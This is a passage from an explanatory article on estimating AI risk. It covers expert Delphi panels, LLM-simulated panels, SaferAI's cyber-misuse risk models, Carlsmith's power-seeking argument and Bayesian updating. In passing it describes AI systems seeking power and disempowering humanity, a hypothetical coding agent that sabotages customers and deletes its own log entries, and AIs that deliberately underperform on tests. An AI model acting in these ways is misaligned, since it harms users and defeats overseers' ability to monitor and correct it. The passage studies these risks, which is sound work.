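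Each rule suits a different view of why experts disagree. If exactly one of the three experts is right and nobody can tell which, the mean is the correct probability. If all three are interpreting the same evidence with random errors that multiply the odds up or down, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. A company that had promised to postpone any launch with a risk above 2% would postpone this one if it used the mean and go ahead if it used either of the other two rules. It should therefore choose the rule before it sees the numbers.

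Ranges raise a similar problem. If one expert is sure that a value lies between 1 and 2 and another is sure it lies between 9 and 10, averaging their limits gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider impossible. Mixing their probability distributions keeps both possibilities. IDEA studies usually average the limits because it is simple, but Hemming and colleagues' guide cites tests on 73 elicitation studies in which averaging did poorly compared with combining distributions.

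### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran three Delphi rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. They recruited through an expert database, nominations by colleagues, a public sign-up form and professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited from the database and nominations, 163 took part, and about 110 more came through the form or the networks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. About 79% came from Europe or North America, and nine worked at frontier AI companies. All three rounds were completed by 214 participants.

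Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Specialists bring relevant knowledge, but they may also worry more than others about the dangers they study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than the wider field.

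For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was in the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

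Under business as usual, 18 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With mitigations, that fell to 12%, and the chance for competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers, fell from 16.6% to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

These figures are means, and the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. If 80 of 100 experts say 1% and the other 20 say 50%, the mean is 10.8% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% line as a reference level and say that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. For false information, one of the five risks with the highest average severity, the estimate was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

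The definition of catastrophe covered mass deaths, huge financial losses, a power failure across several countries, and a total surveillance state. After pilot testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. This left a gap between the top two levels, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither. One participant asked whether harm meant all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Two experts who agreed about the future could give very different estimates if they interpreted harm differently.

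The 18 estimates also do not give an overall forecast. If there were 18 independent risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks tended to occur together, the overall chance could be as low as that of the most likely one, about 22%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

A Delphi study is supposed to work by having experts revise their answers, but the main text has no figures for how much they did. The later forms already contained each expert's previous answers, so the easiest choice was to leave them unchanged. Experts also received the group's distributions and anonymous comments, with AI-generated summaries above the comments that may have emphasised some arguments over others. Without the size of the revisions, readers cannot tell whether the final numbers reflect three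 rounds of deliberation or mostly first impressions.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these use a threshold of 800 million deaths. The stricter threshold must explain part of the difference. The tournaments also included superforecasters, who tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than domain experts do.

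### Panels simulated by language models

Lorenz and Fritz replace the people in a Delphi study with a language model. They give it the evidence and the question five times, each time with a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a security compliance officer. Each persona returns an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. The model also acts as mediator, summarising the arguments without attributing them, and the personas then answer again. Such a panel is easy to rerun, which suits anyone tracking a risk. When the researchers added observations from after 2018 to a briefing on melting ice sheets, one panel's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%.

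Lorenz and Fritz checked the panel's estimates against known values by hiding an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and having the panel estimate it from the other scores. Across three benchmarks, panels built on two models from 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between the estimates and the true scores fell from at least 0.71 to 0.30 or below, so the estimates depended heavily on the models' prior information about the agents.

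This test checked the panellists' answers against true scores, but the task was easier than forecasting a catastrophe because the panel could see many comparable results. It also used only one round of answers, so it did not test the Delphi feedback. The panellists' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that builds risk models, uses IDEA with human experts and then scales up with simulated ones, because a single risk model can take the humans a month of part-time work. The researchers give a language model five detailed profiles of cybersecurity experts, including a specialist who stages practice attacks on companies. For each profile, the model analyses a benchmark task, assesses how an AI able to solve it would help an attacker,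 sets a range, checks it for overconfidence and gives a single number. The researchers then average the five numbers, without any discussion between the simulated experts.

The simulated experts' estimates rose with the difficulty of the task and changed sensibly when attackers or defences were stronger. They closely matched the estimates of one of two human groups. In another comparison, the simulated experts expected an AI that solves everything on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, to help attackers much less than the humans expected. Murray and colleagues also found that estimates based on two similar benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which shows consistency but does not establish accuracy.

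Agreement with human experts is weaker evidence of a language model's accuracy than it may seem. Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with two human panels that had estimated how likely attackers are to develop working malware with an AI's help. The human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of one of them, so it must have differed from the other by at least 11.6. Nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth. Language models also learn from what experts write, so they may repeat mistakes that are common among experts, and the resulting agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

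The simulated experts are also less independent than five people would be. In a comparison on ransomware, different personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by only 0.5 points after the mediator's summary. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one forecaster asked five times, and their near-unanimity is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models instead.

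Comparing simulated panels with human ones can still expose a badly worded question. When the ransomware study asked about the size of payments, the simulated panels gave much lower figures than the humans. Their written reasons showed that most of the personas had averaged in victims who pay nothing, though the question was only about those who pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. However, the researchers looked for the flaw because the answers disagreed. An ambiguity that led both panels to the same wrong number would have been much harder to notice.

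*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists both elicitation and the validation of risk models among the field's unsolved problems. Settling the malware disagreement would require data on how often real attackers succeed with an AI of a given ability, and SaferAI asked experts because these data are missing.

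## Breaking a catastrophe into steps that can be estimated

Experts have almost no record to go on when asked for the yearly chance that hackers using AI cause a billion-dollar incident. They know more about the separate factors: how many ransomware gangs are active, how often each attacks, and how often an attack gets past the first defences. A risk model describes how such factors lead to harm, uses experts' estimates to give each one a number, and combines the numbers by a fixed rule.

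Engineers draw these models as trees. An event tree begins with a first failure, such as a broken pipe in a reactor, and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. The probability of reaching the end of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it. A fault tree begins with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that would cause it. The first large-scale use of both was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, as Jackson and colleagues recount. Critics attacked its numbers, and the commission withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the study had found that fairly small failures added more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had worried about, and one such failure, a stuck valve, led to the accident at Three Mile Island that same year.

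### A worked example

Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to know how likely criminals are to use the agent to cause more than $1 billion of damage in a year. Its analysts multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that a successful attack does severe harm. They split success into three steps, each conditional on the one before. All the numbers are invented.

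| Parameter | Before the new test | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 200 |
| Attacker gets into a customer's account | 10% | 10% |
| Attacker then avoids detection | 20% | 50% |
| Attacker then reaches systems that many customers share | 5% | 5% |
| Damage then exceeds $1 billion | 5% | 5% |
| Expected billion-dollar incidents per year | 0.01 | 0.025 |

The first column gives about a 1% chance of at least one such incident in a year. The experts had agreed beforehand that the chance of avoiding detection was 20% if the agent failed the hardest tasks on a test of evasion, and 50% if it solved them. A new version of the agent solves them, so the analysts change that one row to 50%, and the yearly risk rises to about 2.5%.

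In a product, multiplying any one parameter by 2.5 multiplies the total by 2.5. But the success rate has little room to rise at steps that attackers already find easy. If they succeed at a step 85% of the time, even a perfect AI can raise the total by a factor of only 1.18. The table can also help people find the source of a disagreement, such as which row explains why the chief scientist and the monitoring engineer gave 0.5% and 8% in their Delphi study.

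### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI set out a six-step method for building such models. Their companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and the team's lists of these gave 560 combinations. Attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states on RAND's five-level scale. The researchers dropped combinations that were unrealistic, rare, near-duplicates or unlikely to change much with AI. Nine remained, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by a leading state.

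The team splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success, and the damage from a successful attack. Separating the first two shows whether AI brings in new attackers or leads existing ones to attack more often. The team breaks down the probability of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving through a network. The team includes an objective only if failing at it would stop the attack.

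If an attacker needs every step, the model multiplies their probabilities. If either of two independent methods is enough and the attacker can try both, the chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

so methods that work 30% and 20% of the time give 44% together. If trying one method rules out the other, the chance is only that of the method chosen.

Narrower steps are easier to match to a test but not always easier to estimate. If an expert knows how often state hackers get into a network, that rate already includes methods no analyst has listed. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also each picture a different attack, so their combined estimates may describe an attack that couldn't happen. The cyber study did not ask its experts to estimate total damage directly, so it gives no evidence on whether the detailed model is more accurate than a simple overall guess.

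The third step sets every value for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The researchers used incident reports, police figures and data from security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and had an expert review each model. To check that reviewers weren't approving the estimates without scrutiny, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and only on planted errors.

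The fourth step links each parameter to an indicator. The team chose two of about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks: Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding bugs. Most of the others used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model for scoring. The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and picked five, ranging from easy to hard. Several of the scenarios depend on social engineering (tricking people), which neither benchmark measures.

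In the fifth step, experts estimate the uplift. For each parameter and each of the five tasks, they assume the task is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten, and that attackers have full use of the AI. They then estimate the parameter's new value. A model with ten parameters needs 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Five simulated experts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

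### Combining the estimates by simulation

The last step uses Monte Carlo simulation to turn the estimates into a distribution for total yearly damage. The team fits a curve to each expert's best guess and range for each parameter. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

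For quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the number of attackers, the curve has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If the most likely number of gangs is 20 and the limits are 10 and 120, the mean is 35. With limits of 15 and 25, the mean falls to 20, although the most likely number hasn't changed. An expert who gives a narrower range can therefore lower the estimated risk without believing that anything has become safer.

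This seems to have happened in the cyber study. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected yearly damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the no-AI values had, which lowered the damage estimates for a reason unrelated to AI's effect on hackers.

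The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts rated AI as already helpful for researching victims and writing personalised emails. That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests these skills, so the estimate must rest mainly on what the language model had already learned about phishing.

The models' damage estimates were clearly higher for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks than for the AI of 2025. The factor that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Because the total is the product of the factors, the team used logarithms to measure each factor's share of the increase. For example, if the number of attackers grows by half and the chance of success doubles, the total triples, and the chance of success accounts for log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the increase.

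The ransomware scenario allows a comparison between human and simulated experts. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the simulated experts' quantities were up to 70% lower, and these gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, attempts and damage per attack were all 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. The gap in total risk exceeded a factor of ten in places. If the human experts are right, the risk estimates for the eight scenarios without human estimates may be far too low.

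The humans also made mistakes. One gave a value only a third of the no-AI figure, which would mean that AI hinders attackers, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes gave less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, even though they were told that the AI could do both. Murray and colleagues present their results as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

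### Steps that rise and fall together

Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, for an average of 0.4. If the three probabilities vary independently, the average chance that all three steps happen is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. If they vary together, because all three steps are easy for a capable AI and hard for a weak one, the average is (0.2³ + 0.6³) / 2 = 0.112. With six steps, assuming that the probabilities vary together instead of independently raises the average by a factor of almost six.

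Multiplying the probabilities still works if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Once the first step has succeeded, the AI is more likely to be the capable kind, so the probability of the second step is 0.5 instead of 0.4. After two successes, the probability of the third is 0.56. The product, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.56, is again 0.112, whereas using 0.4 for all three steps would wrongly give 0.064.

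Such links are common with AI, since a model that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. SaferAI's method captures some of them by having experts estimate every step for an AI of a stated ability. It also draws all the parameters for one run from the same expert, so a pessimistic expert's high estimates are used together. But the draws from one expert's answers are independent of each other. Modelling every link would take many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and estimating a link badly could do more harm than leaving it out.

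The larger factors can also affect each other. When attacks succeed more often, they become more profitable and attract more criminals, but SaferAI's models leave out this effect. If the success rate doubled and the number of attackers grew by half in response, damage would triple. Errors could be more serious still if an AI deliberately underperforms on tests or the testers don't bring out its full ability, because every parameter tied to a benchmark would then be too low.

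### Missing routes and rare disasters

If a catastrophe can happen in several ways, a team that models only one of them will underestimate the risk. Engineers often add a small "leak" probability for causes they haven't thought of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their first models simple.

None of the nine scenarios covers a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. Halstead and Righetti (2025) modelled this risk separately in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, drawing on WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread around the world in 2017. They split the risk into whether attackers can build such a worm, whether they are willing to, and how much damage it would do. The main obstacle they identified for attackers is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm take control without anyone clicking anything.

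Worms also show why average damage is hard to estimate. If 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $10 billion, the mean is about $10.1 million, roughly a hundred times the typical cost. An expert who has seen only typical attacks will estimate far too low. SaferAI asks for the mean and a range around it, but warns in both of its papers that this probably underestimates harm when a few rare events cause most of it. It recommends modelling those events separately.

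Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts, where participants thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds because they cover only part of what could go wrong. The methods do leave out some risks, but other simplifications push the estimates up. The cyber models assume that every attacker gets full use of the AI despite its safeguards, and that defenders don't respond with better tools. A government that treated the results as a guaranteed minimum could therefore overestimate the risk.

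### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known dispute about multiplying the probabilities of steps concerns a catastrophe that has never happened. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each premise in its argument assumes that the earlier ones are true.

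| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
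| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. The estimate covers only this kind of catastrophe, not other ways AI could go badly wrong.

Critics accused him of the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that people who split an event into many stages almost always underestimate its probability, for three reasons. First, people don't adjust enough when they assume that the earlier stages have happened. A forecaster who doubts the first three premises but has to assume they are true should also assume that the pessimists understand AI better than the forecaster does, and raise the remaining probabilities.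 Second, people are reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 99%. Six premises at 99% each give a combined probability of 94%, but six at a cautious 90% give only 53%. Third, the harm may also come about in ways that skip a stage.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the figure "much too low". According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a catastrophe requires all six conditions in Carlsmith's model, whereas any one of several is enough in the model Soares later used. If avoiding catastrophe requires six things to go right and each has a 90% chance, there is a 47% chance that at least one goes wrong. Listing what must go wrong for a catastrophe can therefore produce a lower estimate than listing what must go right to avoid one.

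Carlsmith's defenders reply that his arithmetic is sound. He made each premise conditional on the earlier ones, as the rules of probability require, and a story with six uncertain parts is less likely than any one of them. Most plausible routes to this catastrophe pass through his premises, so the missing routes may add little to the total probability. He also anticipated the problem in an appendix on how arguments with several steps can mislead. The critics claim that such estimates usually come out too low, but they have offered little systematic evidence of that track record.

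The objection about earlier stages is the hardest to dismiss, because writing "given premises 1 to 3" is much easier than imagining what else would be true in that world. But we can't tell from the objection how large the error is, and doubling every estimate that comes from a long chain would be a mistake. A forecaster can check for the error by estimating the whole event directly, then estimating it again using only two or three stages, and looking for the reason if the answers differ.

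In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no reason, and AI had advanced in the intervening year, so the increase neither confirms nor refutes the charge. But the product is sensitive to differences in the premises that few people could justify. Raising the probabilities of the first five premises by about 15% each, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, doubles the result.

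### From a test score to real harm

All of these models need data about the real world, but AI developers mostly have test results. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed this gap among the field's central open problems. Benchmarks help determine whether an AI has a capability, but they don't measure how often criminals would use it or how much harm would follow. This is because test designers want controlled, repeatable tasks, while real attackers adapt to defenders over days or weeks. Scores also stop being informative once AIs solve nearly every task, and some AIs can detect that they are being tested. Experts fill the gap with judgment, so estimates that look like measurements are partly opinion.

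The models also go out of date quickly. Each describes one kind of attack against one set of defences at one point in time, and the AI that the cyber study called state of the art was already a year old by late 2026. Workshop participants generally wanted the models updated when something important changes, such as the release of a much stronger AI system, and not only on fixed dates. They doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

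Checking a model against events is even harder. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction of ten times more damage would be clearly wrong if damage stayed flat. This test works for very large effects, but according to *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, the data are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase caused by AI, because many victims never report attacks and definitions of cybercrime keep changing. Nobody could therefore tell, even afterwards, whether a model that predicted 10% more damage was right.

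The workshop paper suggests building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank three safeguards in the same order. That would be enough to decide which safeguard to fund first, but not whether a risk is below a legal limit. Agreement is weaker evidence if both models use the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

Researchers can also test single parameters with trials that compare people working with and without AI. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before such trials and compare them with the results. This could work for novice hackers, but researchers can't recruit a state's best intelligence unit to attack real targets with and without AI.

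## How far a probability should move when evidence arrives

Experts can agree in advance how much a test result should change a risk model, but most evidence about AI arrives without such an agreement. When someone reports an odd incident or a company releases a stronger model, forecasters have to decide how far to move their probabilities. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule if they can estimate how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis.

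### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Suppose the company with the coding agent puts a 1% chance on the agent sabotaging customers' systems when it can get away with it. Testers run a two-week trial and check whether the agent deletes entries from its own activity log. They think a saboteur would delete entries in 50% of such trials and a harmless agent in 10%, since harmless agents sometimes tidy away files they shouldn't touch.

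The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 50% divided by 10%, or 5. Bayes' rule then says

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

This follows from the more familiar version of the rule, P(danger given evidence) = P(evidence given danger) × P(danger) / P(evidence). The same formula holds for "no danger", and dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(evidence), leaving only the odds and the likelihood ratio.

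The company starts at odds of 1 to 99. If the agent deletes log entries, the odds become 5 to 99, a probability of 5/104, or 4.8%. If the log stays intact, the likelihood ratio is 50% to 90%, or five-ninths, and the probability falls to 0.56%.

The probability that the agent is a saboteur rises from 1% to 4.8%, a smaller increase than many people would expect. Among 10,000 agents like this one, 100 would be saboteurs, and 50 of those would delete entries. Of the 9,900 harmless agents, 990 would also delete entries, so only 50 of the 1,040 agents that delete entries would be saboteurs. The same evidence would take someone who started at 10% to 36%, and someone who started at 50% to 83%.

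The false-alarm rate matters as much as the rate among saboteurs. If harmless agents deleted log entries in only 2% of trials, the ratio would be 25 and the estimate would rise to 20%. Two experts who agree about how a saboteur would behave can therefore draw quite different conclusions from one deletion if they disagree about how often harmless agents delete log entries.

### Why the expected change is zero

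Before the trial, the company can work out how likely each result is. The chance of a deletion is 1% × 50% + 99% × 10%, or 10.4%, which leaves 89.6% for an intact log. Weighting the two new estimates by these chances gives

10.4% × 4.81% + 89.6% × 0.558% = 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%

The average of the probabilities the company could hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is, equals the probability it started with. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, though statisticians and philosophers knew it long before. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) trace it through work by Bruno de Finetti and Bas van Fraassen, among others, and point out that it holds whether someone looks ahead to the next observation or to the next 100 billion.

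Under the rule, nobody should expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. If the company expects its estimate to average 2% after the trial, its estimate should already be 2%. The company can still know which direction is more likely. Here the estimate has about a 90% chance of falling slightly and a 10% chance of rising by a lot more.

If one result would raise an estimate, the opposite result must lower it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the account of Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and wrote in 1631 about how their accusers reasoned. The accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they treated a virtuous life the same way because they believed witches pretend to be good. Each accusation sounded like reasoning from evidence when heard alone, so only someone who saw many cases could notice that no behaviour counted in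 a woman's favour.

### The movement test

It is hard to check whether a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, because outsiders seldom know what likelihoods she had in mind. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only the probabilities she announced. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If she follows Bayes' rule, her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

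The log trial starts with uncertainty of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099.

| Result | Chance | New estimate | Squared movement | p(1 − p) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes entries | 10.4% | 4.81% | 0.001450 | 0.045766 |
| Log stays intact | 89.6% | 0.558% | 0.000020 | 0.005549 |
| Weighted average | | 1% | 0.000168 | 0.009732 |

Uncertainty falls by 0.0099 − 0.009732 on average, which is also 0.000168. (A deletion increases uncertainty, but the likelier result reduces it by enough to compensate.) The two quantities match because, for any change from p to a new estimate p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

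(2p − 1)(p − p′)

The first bracket is fixed before the evidence arrives, and the second averages zero by the conservation rule. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so the expected total movement from a first estimate p to resolution is p(1 − p).

Too much movement suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news or forgets what she knew before it. Too little suggests that she underreacts, or that she reads new evidence as support for what she already thinks. In a 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 estimates that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events. The estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, or about 1% when the smallest trades were excluded. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that people's expectations of their own wages moved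 far more, averaging 518% of the fall in uncertainty.

Such results describe large collections of forecasts, and it is usually impossible to tell from one person's forecasts on one question whether she updates well. Someone who starts at 50% should expect total movement of 0.25, but bad luck with the evidence can produce much more. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a perfect updater has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, which would take roughly eight swings between 25% and 75%. Few real forecasters are that erratic. Movement has no corresponding lower limit, because a perfect updater's estimate may approach the truth in steps so small that they add up to almost no movement.

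This problem is much worse for forecasts of catastrophes. For a forecast that starts at 1%, expected movement is 0.0099, and about 99% of that comes from the one case in a hundred where the catastrophe happens and the estimate ends at 100%. In the other cases, an excellent forecaster and one who pays no attention can produce nearly identical records. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only on data with total movement of at least 3. Reaching that takes, on average, about 12 resolved questions that start at 50%, or about 300 that start at 1%.

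Small random errors also matter more at low probabilities. If a forecaster believes the probability is 1% but randomly reports 0% or 2% whenever asked, the noise adds 0.0002 to expected movement at each revision, more than the entire log trial does. Passing the test doesn't prove skill, because a forecaster who ignores a piece of evidence behaves like a perfect updater who never received it.

Forecasts of a date are even harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be likely for someone who updates perfectly if nobody knows how uncertain she was. In 2025 several well-known forecasters pushed back their dates for human-level AI, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Those reversals alone don't show that they reasoned badly.

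### Forecasters who make small, frequent revisions

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of the way accurate forecasters revise their estimates. It used data from the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015, which produced the first superforecasters, and covered 515 people who worked alone on 481 geopolitical questions, half of which were open for 81 days or less. It measured how many forecasts each person made per question (two on average), how large the changes were (20 percentage points on average), and how often people re-entered the same number. To avoid circularity, it measured these habits on one half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half.

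People who made smaller and more frequent changes were more accurate. The study's Brier scores run from 0 to 2 instead of the usual 0 to 1, and lower is better. According to its statistical model, an untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. One who typically moved by 10 percentage points would score 0.33, and one who moved by 31 would score 0.39. A forecaster who made 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7 would also score 0.33. People who re-entered an old number tended to be slightly less accurate.

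Nobody assigned forecasters to make large or small updates, and those who made small ones had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. The results therefore don't show that people should shrink their updates. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but they improved while the question was open, perhaps because they read more news.

Atanasov and colleagues tested the advice by recalculating everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger changes. Making every change 30% smaller worsened the final forecasts by about 4%, while making changes 20% to 30% larger improved them by 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger changes.

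In the study's one experiment, the organisers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training on base rates, combining sources and updating. Trained forecasters made 12% smaller changes to their forecasts and were about 8% to 10% more accurate. The researchers attribute 29% of this gain in accuracy to the smaller changes. That share is less certain than the gain itself, because the training may have improved people's first forecasts, which would make their later changes smaller even if smaller changes did not improve accuracy.

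In the tournament data, the recalculation suggests that people slightly underreacted, while the movement test suggests that they moved too much. Both can be true. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 75%, back to 45% and then to 65% on something that happens has moved a lot and still finished too low. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a more general explanation, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone tracking AI risk who changes their forecast with each week's news but barely changes it after a major test result would be making both errors.

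The advantage of small steps may also depend on the subject. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to fields such as drug trials, where information arrives in a few large pieces. The release of a much stronger AI model may resemble a drug trial more than the slow build-up to an election.

### Carlsmith on predictable updating

People often become more worried about AI when they try a new model, even when it is about as good as they expected. Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* examines this pattern, using his own record as an example. Dividing his 5% risk estimate by the 65% probability he gave its first premise yields a risk of only about 8% if sufficiently advanced systems are built. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would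 warrant, so his 5% estimate had been too low.

The essay's main example concerns GPT-6, which was then a distant prospect. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

If a forecaster says 10% today because the danger doesn't feel real yet, she will predictably raise her estimate when the evidence she already expects arrives. Carlsmith suggests that she imagine that evidence in detail and include her reaction to it in today's estimate.

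Under the conservation rule, an estimate should never have more than a 1 in x chance of growing x-fold, because otherwise that outcome alone would pull the average of possible future estimates above today's figure. Someone at 1% should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to the sceptic David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million and so should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of evidence ever raising his estimate to 0.2%. (Thorstad also doubts that estimating AI risk makes methodological sense, which Carlsmith suspects is the bigger disagreement.) The same limit applies to pessimists, so someone 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

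Growing steadily more worried can be reasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is drifting down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. There is therefore an 80% chance that the passengers will see no sign and should raise their estimate to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position, and may reasonably become more worried for years before becoming less so. But the passengers' estimate should rise by only two percentage points. If it jumps to 50% when no sign appears, either their earlier estimate was wrong or they are overreacting now.

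One objection is that people may judge a danger less accurately when it is close and they are afraid. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane, so she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance to match. Carlsmith accepts this and says that deciding when to trust a future self is a matter of judgment. He usually trusts his future self more because that person will have seen more evidence, and he would do the same if his future self were less afraid.

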